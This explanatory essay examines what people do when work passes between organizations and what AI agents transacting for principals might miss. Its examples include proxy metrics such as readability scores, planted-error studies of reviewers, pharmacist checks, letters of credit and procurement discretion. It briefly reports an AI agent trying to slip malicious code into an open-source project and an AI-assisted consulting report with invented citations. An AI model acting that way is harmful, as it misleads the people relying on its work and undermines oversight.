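# Human judgment at handoffs between organizations when AI agents transact with each other

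## What does a person do when work passes from one organization to another?

A handoff is the point at which one organization's output becomes another's input, as when a laboratory reports a result to a clinic or a builder turns a bridge over to a city. The term covers everything from the first agreement on terms to the last payment. Much of this is done through documents. The buyer writes a specification, meaning the written terms that the deliverable must meet, and the seller sends back evidence that the deliverable meets them. But the specification holds only part of the buyer's need, which is what the buying organization or the people it serves require. People have traditionally made up the difference by looking at what arrived and using what they know about its purpose that nobody put in the contract.

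AI agents could change who looks at the work when it passes from one organization to another. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions, such as sending offers or releasing payments, for a person or organization, called its principal. When a buyer's agent and a seller's agent settle terms, test results and payment, documents still pass between the organizations, but perhaps no person opens them. How much that matters depends on what people were doing at the handoff.

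### The stages of a handoff

Suppose a hospital sends home many patients who read Spanish more easily than English, so it buys translations of its discharge leaflets, which list a patient's medicines, doses and warning signs.

The handoff begins when somebody specifies the work. The ward nurses know the need firsthand because they have seen patients come back ill after misreading a leaflet. A procurement officer turns that need into contract terms a supplier can price: a readability score of at least 60, a 98% match with the hospital's glossary of medical terms, and a delivery date. The officer then meets the seller's account manager to negotiate, and a good officer uses part of the meeting to find out why the cheapest bid is so cheap. A translator produces the leaflets and asks about any sentence in the original that makes no sense.

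The next step is certification, a statement by the seller or a third party that the deliverable meets the stated criteria. Traditionally, a second translator or an outside inspector signs it and stakes their professional reputation on it. The seller attaches metric evidence, meaning scores, test results, certificates and logs offered as proof. Acceptance is the receiving side's decision that the deliverable is good enough, and it usually triggers payment. Someone from the ward might read a few leaflets first, or the procurement officer might only compare the numbers with the contract. An accounts clerk pays after matching the invoice to the order and the delivery note. In a dispute, contract managers argue first, then lawyers, and finally a judge or arbitrator decides using only documents and witnesses.

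*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) divides a transaction between agents more finely, into ten stages: discovery, negotiation, a binding obligation, a check before work starts, execution, submission of evidence, verification, adjudication, an instruction to settle, and finality. It is a company's proposal, not a record of practice. It allows human arbiters among the verifiers, but a person takes part only when the obligation's verification policy requires one.

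### The leaflet that passed

Flesch, in *How to Write Plain English*, describes the readability formula that he built in the early 1940s, and the hospital's contract relies on it. The formula combines average sentence length in words with average word length in syllables to give a number between 0 and 100, and a higher number means easier text. In its usual form:

Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

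Flesch advises a writer with a poor score to shorten the words and sentences "until you get the score you want". Adaptations for other languages change the weights, so the arithmetic here applies only to English.

Suppose a leaflet contains this passage: "Take one tablet in the morning and one in the evening. Patients with reduced kidney function must take only one tablet daily, because the medication accumulates in the body." It has 29 words and 47 syllables and scores 55, which fails. The seller's editor has to get a few hundred leaflets over 60 by Friday. She breaks up long sentences where that is quick, but she deletes the one about kidneys, and the remaining text scores 88. A more careful editor could have written "If your kidneys are weak, take just one tablet a day. The drug can build up in your body", and the whole passage would have scored higher, at 95. Both versions pass, but deleting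 the sentence takes less time than rewriting it.

The glossary match does not expose the gap either. The seller computes it over the terms in the finished translation, so a deleted sentence's terms are not counted. Even a count over the original text would allow two terms in a hundred to go missing. The leaflets arrive on time, and a nurse going through one with a patient who has poor kidney function sees that the line about the lower dose is missing. Nothing in the contract required her to look for it. The leaflet is conforming but unfit, meaning that it meets its specification but not the need it was ordered for.

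Omissions of this kind occur even when no seller is trying to raise a score. In *What's Going On With Me* (Eisinger, Holderried and colleagues, 2025), a 2023 version of GPT-4 rewrote three made-up German discharge letters for patients, five times each. The originals contained 72 points that mattered for patient safety. The new letters were easier to read, but 11 of the 72 points were missing from most of them, and the majority of those 11 concerned preventing complications. The clinicians who rated the letters gave full credit to a sentence that named ibuprofen as a painkiller to avoid and partial credit to one that mentioned only "anti-inflammatory pain medications", a difference that a readability score doesn't measure.

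Human translators leave things out and get things wrong too. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared a machine translation system with professional translators on 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued. Errors serious enough to affect care appeared in 7% of the professionals' Spanish sections and 20% of their Chinese ones. The machine matched the professionals in Spanish but did far worse in the other languages, with such errors in 92% of Somali sections. One translation kept the patient's line "I do not feel good" but omitted the instruction to take rescue medicine. Martos and colleagues note that US rules already forbid machine translation of medical documents without human review where accuracy is essential.

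The hospital had reasonably used the readability score as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the need. *Challenges of using generative artificial intelligence for diabetes patient education* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting foot-care material from an eleventh-grade to a sixth-grade level raised the share of students who could understand it unaided from under 20% to over 60%. But a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people or systems optimize for it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. In ordinary writing, short sentences tend to come from people who are trying to be clear, so the score carries some information about clarity. Once payment depends on the score, a seller can produce short sentences without trying to be clear. *Toolkit Part 7*, which Jeanne McGee wrote for the US Centers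 for Medicare & Medicaid Services, advises caution partly because imposing a grade-level requirement "has the potential to do harm". The pressure exists in AI work too. *Why We Need Patients and Community at the Center* (2026) reports that most plain-language prompts for AI health advice rely mainly on readability scores to benchmark performance. A passing score can drift further from the need when the seller optimizes harder for it.

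### Four things that people do

Catching a problem, as the nurse did, is one of four jobs that people do at handoffs. The jobs are easy to confuse because one person may do several of them in an afternoon.

Detecting a breach of the specification means comparing the deliverable with the written terms. A leaflet that scores 55 or arrives a week late is in breach. A clerk with no medical knowledge can detect either problem, and a short program could too.

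Only someone who knows what a deliverable is needed for can notice that it meets the specification but is still unfit. The nurse knows the drug and the patients. Skill with language alone would not have been enough. The professional translators who graded the Seattle leaflets sometimes could not decide whether an error mattered clinically, so Martos and colleagues passed those cases to pediatricians.

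People also grant waivers, accepting something that breaks the written terms because it serves the need. Suppose a leaflet on methotrexate scores 57 only because the drug's four-syllable name keeps coming up. The nurse finds the leaflet clear, and the procurement officer accepts it. To waive a term well, a person has to judge from the content that the breach is harmless. On the Seattle scale, the loss of "on-call" from a line with a phone number had no effect on care, while the loss of the instruction to take rescue medicine counted as harm to the patient. A rule that counted omissions would treat both alike. Granting a waiver also takes authority, which the officer has and the nurse may not.

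A person can also reopen the terms. The nurse rings the procurement officer, the officer rings the seller, and the next contract requires every dose and warning in the original to appear in the translation. The seller may want more money for that. Reopening the terms is slow and sometimes unpleasant, but it changes every later leaflet, whereas catching one bad leaflet protects only the patients who would have received it. An honest account manager can also prompt a change in the terms before anyone signs, by telling the officer that a readability score is the wrong thing to buy.

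People do not always do the four jobs well. Nurses skim, and buyers accept deliveries without checking them. How often anyone catches an error has to be measured.

### Why the specification leaves part of the need out

The hospital wrote a bad contract, and the new clause fixes the problem of missing warnings. But the economics of incomplete contracts gives reasons to expect another gap in the contract.

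Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, observe that parties often cannot practicably specify every contingency that matters. In particular, the parties may be unable to describe the possible states of the world in enough detail for a court to verify later which of them came about. The nurse and the seller both understand what it means for a worried patient to follow a leaflet at home, but a judge can hardly establish from the file whether a worried patient could follow a given leaflet last March. So the parties write down something a judge can check, such as a readability score. If this is right, parties use proxies partly because they want an enforceable contract, and more diligent drafting will not remove that reason. In Moore and Hart's account, the parties can build into the contract a way of revising it.

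Transaction cost economics, the school of Oliver Williamson, emphasizes a different explanation for incomplete contracts. Klein (2013), in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, summarizes it as bounded rationality, meaning people's limited capacity to foresee and calculate. Which explanation matters more makes a practical difference for AI agents. An agent that can draft four hundred clauses for very little money relaxes the limits Williamson had in mind, but a court still cannot observe whether a patient understood.

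In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole agree that most real contracts are vague or silent on significant matters, but they argue that the parties can still reach an optimal contract if they can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs. The parties write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details when they learn them. The hospital could therefore contract without foreseeing a missing kidney warning, as long as it could estimate the probabilities of the losses a bad leaflet might cause it. The result holds if the parties can commit not to renegotiate, or if they can renegotiate but are risk averse. It is a fair criticism of the theory Maskin and Tirole address, whose models already assume that much foresight. A procurement office would find it hard to follow as advice, since few offices could estimate the probabilities.

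### Why the receiver sees conclusions without the evidence

Even with a better contract, the receiving side would still work mostly from other people's conclusions. James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958). *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) quotes their definition, in which someone draws conclusions from the evidence and passes on to everyone else "the inferences, instead of the evidence itself". In March and Simon's example, a pile of questionnaires reaches the rest of the organization as a few statistical tables. Recipients can check whether the tables are consistent with one another, but beyond that they have to rely on their confidence in the source and what they know of its biases.

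In the leaflet purchase this happens several times. The translator hesitates about whether a dose applies to adults or to children and picks adults. The reviser sees only a clean sentence. The certificate has "98%" on it, and the procurement officer sees only a pass. Nobody has misbehaved, and the hospital is paying a translation firm so that it does not have to weigh such evidence itself. But this arrangement makes knowledge about the source valuable. A buyer who had seen the Seattle figures would worry much less about the machine's Spanish than about its Somali, even though the certificates for both might look the same.

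That kind of knowledge is harder to get when the source is a model. Hansen and Borch drew on 182 interviews in the finance industry, 45 of them with people who applied machine learning to trading, investment or risk. They concluded that the models reduce uncertainty about markets but create new uncertainty about how they arrive at their output.

The loss can be more complete between AI agents. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that one component of an agent system usually passes the next a finished item, such as a search query or a filled-in field. An agent that was almost undecided between two options can produce the same item as one that was sure. The next component then treats an uncertain choice as a certain one, which is the "laundering" in the title. When the researchers sent a signal of uncertainty along with the item, downstream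 overconfidence fell in every model they compared. They studied components within a single system, whose designer wants uncertainty to be passed on, whereas a seller's agent has a commercial reason not to disclose its uncertainty to a buyer's agent.

### When both sides are agents

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan state the danger plainly: an agent can act with valid authority, pay an honest merchant who delivers exactly what it asked for, and still leave its user worse off, because it asked for the wrong thing. They then divide a transaction into six questions, about authorization, execution, performance, attribution, loss and settlement. Performance, in their scheme, is whether the action satisfied the obligation that the parties signed. That is breach detection. None of the six asks whether the obligation was the right one to sign, although the question about loss could bring the harm to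 light afterwards. The parties can renegotiate freely until they sign, and from then on the signed obligation is the reference for everything that follows.

If the hospital's purchase went through such a system, with agents acting for both sides, the buyer's agent would compare 88 with 60, find the glossary match and the date in order, and release the money. It could still detect a breach, and might well do so better than a person, since fatigue does not affect software. It might not be able to do the other three jobs. An agent can notice that the leaflet is unfit only if it has some access to a need that nobody wrote down. It can waive a term or reopen the contract only if its principal has authorized it to and it has some reason to do so.

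## How many errors do people catch at these points?

Pharmacists at a Chinese hospital for women and children stopped more than 500 prescribing errors in three months, 76 of them severe, according to *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists*. It is unclear what share of all errors they caught, because a log of interceptions leaves out the errors they missed.

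Many figures on human checking have the same gap. The number of errors that a check removes is a product of four quantities:

Errors removed = items checked × errors per item × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors corrected

A count of the errors a checker catches doesn't show how many the checker missed, which is what a buyer would most want to know before replacing the checker. To measure the misses, a researcher has to know where the errors are before the checking starts, and the surest way is to insert them deliberately.

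### Errors planted in journal papers

Schroter and colleagues did this with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in a trial published in 2008. Peer review is a handoff too, because a research group submits a manuscript to a journal and outside reviewers advise the editor on whether to accept it. The researchers took three reports of randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, removed whatever identified the authors, and inserted nine major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that the journal invited 607 reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on*, which also mentions five minor errors, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper.

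On average, reviewers found 29% to 33% of the major errors, but individuals differed a lot. The standard deviation for the lowest average was 1.9 errors, so a reviewer one standard deviation below that mean found no more than one major error. All the reviewers had agreed to take part in a study, so they may have read more carefully than usual.

Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If two reviewers each independently notice 29% of the major errors, together they notice about half (1 − 0.71²). Three would notice about 64%. The true figures are probably lower, because some errors are obvious to everyone and others to almost no one. When two checkers tend to make mistakes on the same cases, their mistakes are called correlated errors, and the second checker adds less than this calculation would give.

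In the reviewers' defense, one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, so a reviewer who finds one may sensibly stop looking, and the journal loses little if it never hears about the other eight. Their task is also less clearly defined than a count of errors suggests. *The present and future of peer review* notes that there is no consensus on what peer review is for, which makes it hard to judge whether it succeeds.

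Still, other evidence points the same way. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials. *The present and future of peer review* cites research which found that 18% of statistical results in psychology journals were reported incorrectly, even after peer review. A program can recompute many such results from the numbers printed beside them. Training might help human reviewers, but trials of ways to improve peer review have had mixed results.

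### Prescriptions

A pharmacist is in a better position to catch errors than a journal reviewer because she can call the doctor. But the pharmacist and doctor often work for the same hospital, so neither has a reason to hide anything, as a seller might. The results for pharmacists may therefore overstate how well people catch errors between separate companies.

Published rates vary widely. *Pharmacists' Interventions on Electronic Prescriptions from Various Specialty Wards* found that pharmacists in a Malaysian public hospital intervened on 3.2% of electronic prescriptions, and it lists other studies with rates from 0.68% to 45.1%. The rates probably differ partly because the studies counted different things. Pharmacists sometimes intervene because a drug is out of stock or the hospital has switched to a cheaper brand, and neither is an error by the doctor. Comparisons within one hospital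 are more useful.

*The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* reports counts from a Chinese service that prepares intravenous drugs, where pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that review software had already approved. In the control group, they judged 94 of 39,798 prescriptions improper, or 0.24%. In a second group, where the work had been reorganized, they judged 400 of 39,810 improper, or 1%. The faults included wrong drugs, wrong doses and wrong volumes of diluting fluid. If the two sets of prescriptions were alike and the extra findings were real, pharmacists in the control group missed at least three quarters of the errors they would have found under the reorganized system.

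*A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists' impact on prescribing errors* compared a period before clinical pharmacists intervened in a surgical intensive care unit with two later phases in which they did.

| | Before | First phase with pharmacists | Second phase with pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medications monitored | 11,755 | 12,135 | 12,329 |
| Rate of prescribing errors | 14.12% | 5.13% | 3.25% |
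| Rate of potentially severe errors | 9.87% | 3.11% | 1.84% |
| Cases of a drug indicated but not prescribed | 361 | 126 | 82 |

The error rate fell by 64% in the first phase and by 77% in the second. This was a before-and-after study, so other changes on the ward may have contributed. Errors also declined within the first phase, from 348 to 274, which the study treats as a sign of learning, so interception does not explain the whole fall. A doctor whom a pharmacist corrects may not repeat the mistake, but a checker who only passes or fails each prescription would not have that effect.

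The pharmacists and doctors agreed on about four in five interventions. In the rest, the pharmacist may have been wrong, or the doctor may have had a reason that was not in the chart.

These studies give a rough baseline for how many errors people correct. A reader who gets a document without background notices about three in ten of the serious errors in it. A specialist who works alongside the author, knows the patient and can argue back may help cut errors by two thirds to three quarters. The figures measure different things, since the first is a share of planted errors and the second is a change over time. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that it matters a good deal whether a checker can find out what the work is for.

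### Auditors and other official checkers

Auditors certify companies' accounts before the accounts reach investors. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied who brings large frauds to light. They began with 2,171 securities class actions (lawsuits by shareholders) from 1996 to 2004. They kept only cases against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then dropped those that a court had dismissed or that had settled for under $3 million, which left 216. All 216 are alleged frauds, because companies settle such suits before a verdict.

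For each case, the team searched the news coverage, about 800 articles on average, to find who had prompted the exposure. A research assistant and at least one of the economists coded every case separately, and the economists coded them all again a year later. Their conclusions sometimes differ from the popular account. For example, the economists credit the exposure of Enron, the energy company, to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press usually calls the whistleblower.

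Auditors exposed 10% of the frauds, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, exposed 7%. Employees exposed 17%, while journalists and regulators from outside finance exposed 13% each. Dyck and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to the effort it takes to discover fraud. Employees and these other regulators learn about a company through their ordinary work, whereas a securities regulator has to seek that information out.

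Rewards also matter. In health care, where the law often gives a whistleblower 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly. Auditors are paid by the companies they audit, and those who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who did not.

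When an auditor makes a company correct its books before publication, no lawsuit follows and the case never enters the sample, so 10% is not the auditors' catch rate. The auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals and a 2002 standard that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud.

### A report that the buyer accepted

The receiving side can miss errors that a well-placed outsider sees at once. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, the consulting and accounting firm, to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department received the report in June 2025 and published it in July.

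According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), the 237-page report cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told the press after he came across a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of constitutional law at the same university. He had never heard of the book, its title was outside her field, and he thought it "sounded preposterous".

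Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations learned of the errors in Deloitte's work when a journalist called. A deputy secretary sent Deloitte an email marked urgent, asking for an answer by the end of the day. In another message, the deputy secretary listed specific faults. A quotation attributed to paragraph 30 of a source came from paragraph 9, and a case citation that Deloitte had used three times belonged to an unrelated migration case, as anyone who looked it up would have seen. The department then asked Deloitte to recheck every reference itself and give a personal assurance that it had done so, which left the department relying on Deloitte's word much as it had before.

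"My people should not be checking a third-party provider's footnotes," said Natalie James, who heads the department, as The Nightly reported. She has a point, because a department hires consultants partly so that its own staff don't have to do the research, and verifying every line would save them much less work. But staff could have checked a few random footnotes in an afternoon, and with so many errors, there is a fair chance they would have found one.

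Deloitte repaid A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*. That is about 22% of the contract. The corrected report disclosed that a generative AI system had helped produce it. Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, and the department agreed that the substance was still valid. If they are right, the report was careless but still fit for its purpose, though few readers could confirm that without redoing some of the review.

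One case can't show how often people catch errors, and this one became public because someone outside happened to know the field. An unread report with the same faults would have stayed on the department's website. People sometimes stop bad work before they accept it. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the human maintainer of an open-source project caught and refused malicious code that an AI agent had tried to insert.

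### Waivers in international trade

Letters of credit provide unusually good data on waivers, because banks keep a file on each transaction. A letter of credit is a promise by the buyer's bank to pay an overseas seller once the seller presents certain documents, typically an invoice, a packing list, an insurance certificate and proof of shipment. If the documents match the letter's terms, the bank must pay even if the buyer is unhappy with the goods. Otherwise, the seller has no right to payment under the letter unless the buyer waives the defect.

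Mann (2000), in *The Role of Letters of Credit in Payment Transactions*, visited five banks in the United States in the summer of 1999 and reviewed 100 transactions at each, half from the buyer's side and half from the seller's. Only 27% of the 500 sets of documents met the terms of the letter of credit. Bankers had told him about problems such as missing papers, late papers and shipment details that did not quite match the letter. The buyers waived the defects and paid in full in every case but one.

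A checker that enforced the written terms to the letter would have blocked payment in about 365 of the 500 transactions, although the buyer was willing to pay in nearly all of them. A purchasing agent told to release money only against conforming documents could apply its instructions correctly and still stop much of this trade.

The same figures are weaker evidence that waiving a defect takes judgment. Buyers waived the defect in all but one of those 365 cases, so waiving every defect automatically would have produced almost the same result. The figures don't show whether each buyer looked at the defect and saw that it was harmless, or whether they all wanted the goods and signed whatever the bank put in front of them.

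Mann was trying to explain why businesses pay for a guarantee whose conditions they so often fail to meet. His main answer is that a bank's willingness to issue the letter signals to the seller that the buyer will not withhold payment for illegitimate reasons. If so, sellers can submit sloppy paperwork because they expect the other side not to abuse its power to refuse it. A buyer's agent instructed to get the best price might use the same defects to demand a discount.

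Mann relied on the banks' own records of what counted as a defect, and he acknowledged that the banks could have erred. Gillette (2000), in *Letters of Credit as Signals*, questioned his reliance on bank officials alone to work out what the letters are for. That objection bears more on Mann's explanation than on his count of waivers. Another commentary, *Informality as a Bilateral Assurance Mechanism*, praised the survey as detailed and thorough but called its subject a specialized corner of commercial practice. This is a good reason not to assume that buyers of bridges or software waive defects as freely.

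### Discretion in public purchasing

Besides waiving defects, procurement officers use their discretion to decide whom to invite, what to ask for and when to buy. Two large studies have measured in money how well they make these decisions.

*The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment with the government of Punjab, in Pakistan, where officers buy for public offices and monitors have to approve the spending. The experiment covered about 600 officers, shifting authority from the monitors to some of them and offering some of them performance pay. Greater autonomy on its own lowered prices by about 9% without lowering quality. It helped most where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect, except under monitors who approved purchases promptly.

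The monitors existed to protect public money, but the offices paid less when the monitors had less say, so this human check was making things worse. This is evidence for giving officers discretion and against the assumption that adding another person at a handoff always improves it.

Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, examined 16 million public purchases made in Russia between 2011 and 2016. They used the contract text to group purchases of near-identical goods, so that they could compare what different buyers paid. Many organizations worked with several procurement officers, and many officers worked for several organizations. When a school or hospital switched to a more effective officer, its prices dropped sharply, which let the economists separate the officer's effect from the organization's.

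Officers and organizations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, with each responsible for about half of that. They also accounted for 24% of the variation in spending quality, which covers delays, renegotiations and cost overruns. Buyers who paid less also tended to do better on quality. If the worst quarter of buyers performed like those at the 75th percentile, the state would save an estimated 12% of its procurement spending, or about $10 billion a year.

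The good officers set lower maximum prices and attracted and admitted more bidders. In the economists' model, ineffective buyers drive up costs through, for example, unusual product specifications, so part of the skill would be writing terms that ordinary suppliers can meet.

The 39% measures how much buyers differ, and bad buyers contribute to it as much as good ones, so it should not be read as the value of human judgment. Software that bought as well as the median officer would outperform half of them. A simple rule also made up for some of the weaker buyers' lack of skill. Russia at times paid winning bidders who offered foreign goods only 85% of their bid. Best and colleagues estimate that this rule cut prices by 12% when the least effective quarter of buyers applied it, and by 0.7% when the most effective quarter did.

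These findings concern off-the-shelf goods, for which the officer's task is to pay as little as possible within the rules. The economists chose such goods because performance is easy to measure when everyone agrees on what a good purchase is. A specification for printer paper, for example, is unlikely to differ much from what the buyer needs. The findings may apply less to a hospital buying translated leaflets.

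### Work that conforms and is still unfit

The most useful number for judging AI agents at handoffs would be how often people catch conforming but unfit work. None of these studies reports it, and catching such work appears to be the least studied of the four jobs. Schroter and colleagues knew what was wrong with their papers because they had inserted the errors. Mann could compare the documents with the terms of each letter of credit, and the Russian data contained prices. Researchers have no comparable information for an unfit deliverable with good paperwork. To count the misses, someone who knows what was needed has to examine work that everyone else has already passed.

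The intensive care study is the closest comparison. Its most common error was failing to prescribe a drug the patient needed, an omission like the missing kidney warning in the leaflet. Cases fell from 361 to 82 once pharmacists were involved, on a similar number of medications. But a hospital ward follows agreed clinical standards for which drugs to prescribe for which conditions, and the pharmacists were not dealing with a supplier who was paid to reach a score.

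The available figures also can't be added into a total for the economy, because they have no common unit. Some are shares of planted errors, and others are rates per prescription, shares of exposed frauds or percentages of a price. An estimate for even a single industry would need all four quantities in the product at the start of this section. For conforming but unfit work, even the second quantity, how often such work occurs, is unknown.

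A hospital could fairly easily measure the share of errors that people notice. It could take a hundred translated leaflets that pass every contract test and have a nurse or pharmacist choose one necessary warning to delete from each of twenty. It could then send all hundred through the usual acceptance process and count how many of the twenty are rejected. It would have to withdraw the faulty leaflets before any patient received them.

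## What happened where people left the handoff before AI agents?

Companies were taking people out of handoffs decades before language models existed, often for good reasons. The best-known example is Ford's accounts payable department, which Hammer presented in *Reengineering Work* (1990) as a model for other businesses.

### Ford stops asking for invoices

In the early 1980s, Ford had more than 500 people in North America working on payments to suppliers. For each purchase, the department received a copy of the order, a record of what had arrived at the loading dock, and the supplier's invoice. A clerk compared 14 items of data across the three documents and paid if they matched. Otherwise, the clerk held up the payment and investigated, which took up most of the department's time.

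Ford expected new computers to cut the staff by about 20%. Then its managers looked at Mazda, which had five people doing the same job. After adjusting for Mazda's smaller size, they concluded that Ford's department was five times as big as it should be.

Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices. Under the new system, the purchasing department entered each order in a shared database. When goods arrived, a clerk at the dock looked for a matching order, accepted the goods if there was one and sent them back if there wasn't. The computer matched only three items (part number, unit of measure and supplier code) and prepared the check. Where Ford introduced this system, it needed 75% fewer people.

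Hammer had a commercial interest in this story. According to the magazine strategy+business, he and his associates built a consulting practice on stories like it. He reports that Ford's financial records became more accurate but gives no error rates. Still, *How Mobil shed the paper‐work hassle* describes an oil company in Australia that also largely eliminated invoices, so Ford was not an isolated case.

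The accounts clerks had been detecting breaches by comparing paper documents. They never saw the parts and could not have told a good one from a bad one. Ford kept a person at the dock, and workers on the assembly line would soon notice if a part did not fit.

In another of Hammer's examples, a manufacturer's purchasing department handled every order, including cheap supplies that often cost less than the paperwork needed to buy them. The company then let each department order such supplies directly from approved vendors with a credit card, and checked the charges against its own records at the end of the month. This removed the purchasing officer, but the person placing the order knew what the item was for. The hospital equivalent would be ward nurses ordering the leaflets themselves.

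### When a check costs more than it saves

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, objected to inspection more broadly. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), he argued that quality comes from the process that makes a product. Inspection at the end comes too late, because the factory has already paid to make the bad part. He also noted that two inspectors in a row can do worse than one, since each relies on the other. He advised finding out why the process produced defects and fixing the cause.

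Deming did not want to abolish inspection everywhere, and he gave a rule for deciding when to use it. Let p be the share of items that are defective, k1 the cost of checking one item, and k2 the cost of letting a defective item through. Checking everything costs k1 per item. Checking nothing costs p × k2 per item on average. The cheaper policy is therefore:

Check every item if p > k1/k2, and otherwise check none.

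If checking an item costs $40 and missing a defect costs $1,000, checking every item saves money only if more than 4% are defective. Checking a shipment of 100 items costs a buyer $4,000. That prevents $2,000 in losses if 2% of the items are defective, and $10,000 if 10% are.

The rule is always to check either all of the items or none of them. Checking half costs exactly halfway between those two options, so one of them is always at least as cheap. This holds when the process is stable, meaning that the defect rate does not drift and one item's quality does not help predict the next item's.

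Deming's rule also assumes that a check finds every defect. If it finds only a share d, the break-even point becomes k1/(d × k2). The *BMJ* reviewers found about three in ten of the planted errors. At that rate, the break-even point in this example rises from 4% to about 13%, which makes a mediocre human check harder to justify. The answer also depends heavily on k2, which may be little more than a guess. If a missing kidney warning costs $100,000 instead of $1,000, even a defect rate of 0.1% would justify a perfect $40 check.

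Manufacturers applied similar reasoning when they began to certify suppliers, with people judging the factory instead of each shipment. A buyer's engineers would visit the supplier's plant, study its process and records, and watch the quality of its deliveries for a while. If the engineers were satisfied, the buyer stopped inspecting incoming parts and sent them straight to the production line.

The arrangement also had a backstop, because a bad batch of parts caused trouble on the production line within days or weeks, and the buyer could then withdraw the certification. A hospital that buys leaflets may get no such signal. If a patient takes the wrong dose and comes back ill, the ward may never connect the illness with the leaflet.

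### What a sample can miss

Deming's rule is not much help to a buyer who doesn't know the defect rate or whose supplier is good one month and bad the next. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed acceptance sampling for that situation in the 1920s. The buyer inspects a random sample of items from a delivery, called a lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result.

Suppose the buyer tests 50 items and accepts the lot if at most one is defective. For a large lot with a defect rate of p, the chance of finding no defects is (1 − p)⁵⁰, and the chance of finding exactly one is 50 × p × (1 − p)⁴⁹. Adding the two gives the chance that the lot passes:

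| Share of the lot that is defective | Chance that the lot passes |
|---|---|
| 2% | 74% |
| 4% | 40% |
| 10% | 3% |

The plan rejects about a quarter of lots that have only 2% defects, but it stops nearly all of the really bad ones. At $40 a check, it costs $2,000 whether the lot contains 5,000 items or 50,000. This is a good bargain if the test can detect the defect and the seller hasn't made the lot to suit the test.

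If the tester notices only three in ten defects, a lot with 10% defects appears to have 3%, and its chance of passing rises from 3% to about 56%. If the test can't detect the defect, every lot passes. The hospital's readability score couldn't detect that the warning about kidneys was missing, and deleting the warning raised the score.

A seller who knows which boxes the buyer will open can put the good items there. Choosing boxes at random prevents this, and the possibility of a random check can deter other tricks. But random checks don't catch a seller who improves what the buyer measures on every item and neglects the rest. If the translation firm's editor had deleted the awkward sentences from all the leaflets, samples of 50 and 500 would both have passed.

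Measurements are often a good guide to whether a machine part will meet the need. A shaft with the specified diameter and hardness, for example, is usually a good shaft. Measurements can be a much poorer guide for things like leaflets and advertisements.

### How machines buy an advertisement

Automated online advertising is probably the longest-running case of machines buying from machines using metrics as evidence. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a trade body for large American advertisers, examined it in detail in its *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023).

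A sale begins when someone opens a web page with room for an ad. The publisher's software offers the space through a supply-side platform, a program that sells for publishers. That platform requests bids from demand-side platforms, which buy for advertisers. Each demand-side platform compares the offer with settings that an advertiser or its agency entered earlier, such as the audience, the budget and any sites to avoid, and may then bid. The winning ad appears while the page is still loading, so nobody on the buying side has looked at the page.

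Advertisers hire verification firms such as DoubleVerify and IAS to find out what they are getting. These firms can screen out suspicious traffic before a bid. After the sale, code reports whether the ad was on the screen. A display ad counts as "viewable" if at least half of its pixels were in view for one continuous second, or two seconds for a video ad. The Media Rating Council, an industry body, wrote this standard and accredits firms to measure it.

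Advertisers want people to notice an ad and eventually buy something. Viewability was a sensible proxy to measure, since nobody can respond to an ad they never scrolled down to, but meeting the standard shows only that a person had an opportunity to see the ad.

It also made sense to leave people out of the individual sale. Advertisers paid an average of $2.66 per thousand impressions (showings of an ad), according to the June 2023 edition of ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study*. A bad impression therefore cost about a quarter of a cent. By Deming's rule, having a person check each impression would always cost too much to be worthwhile.

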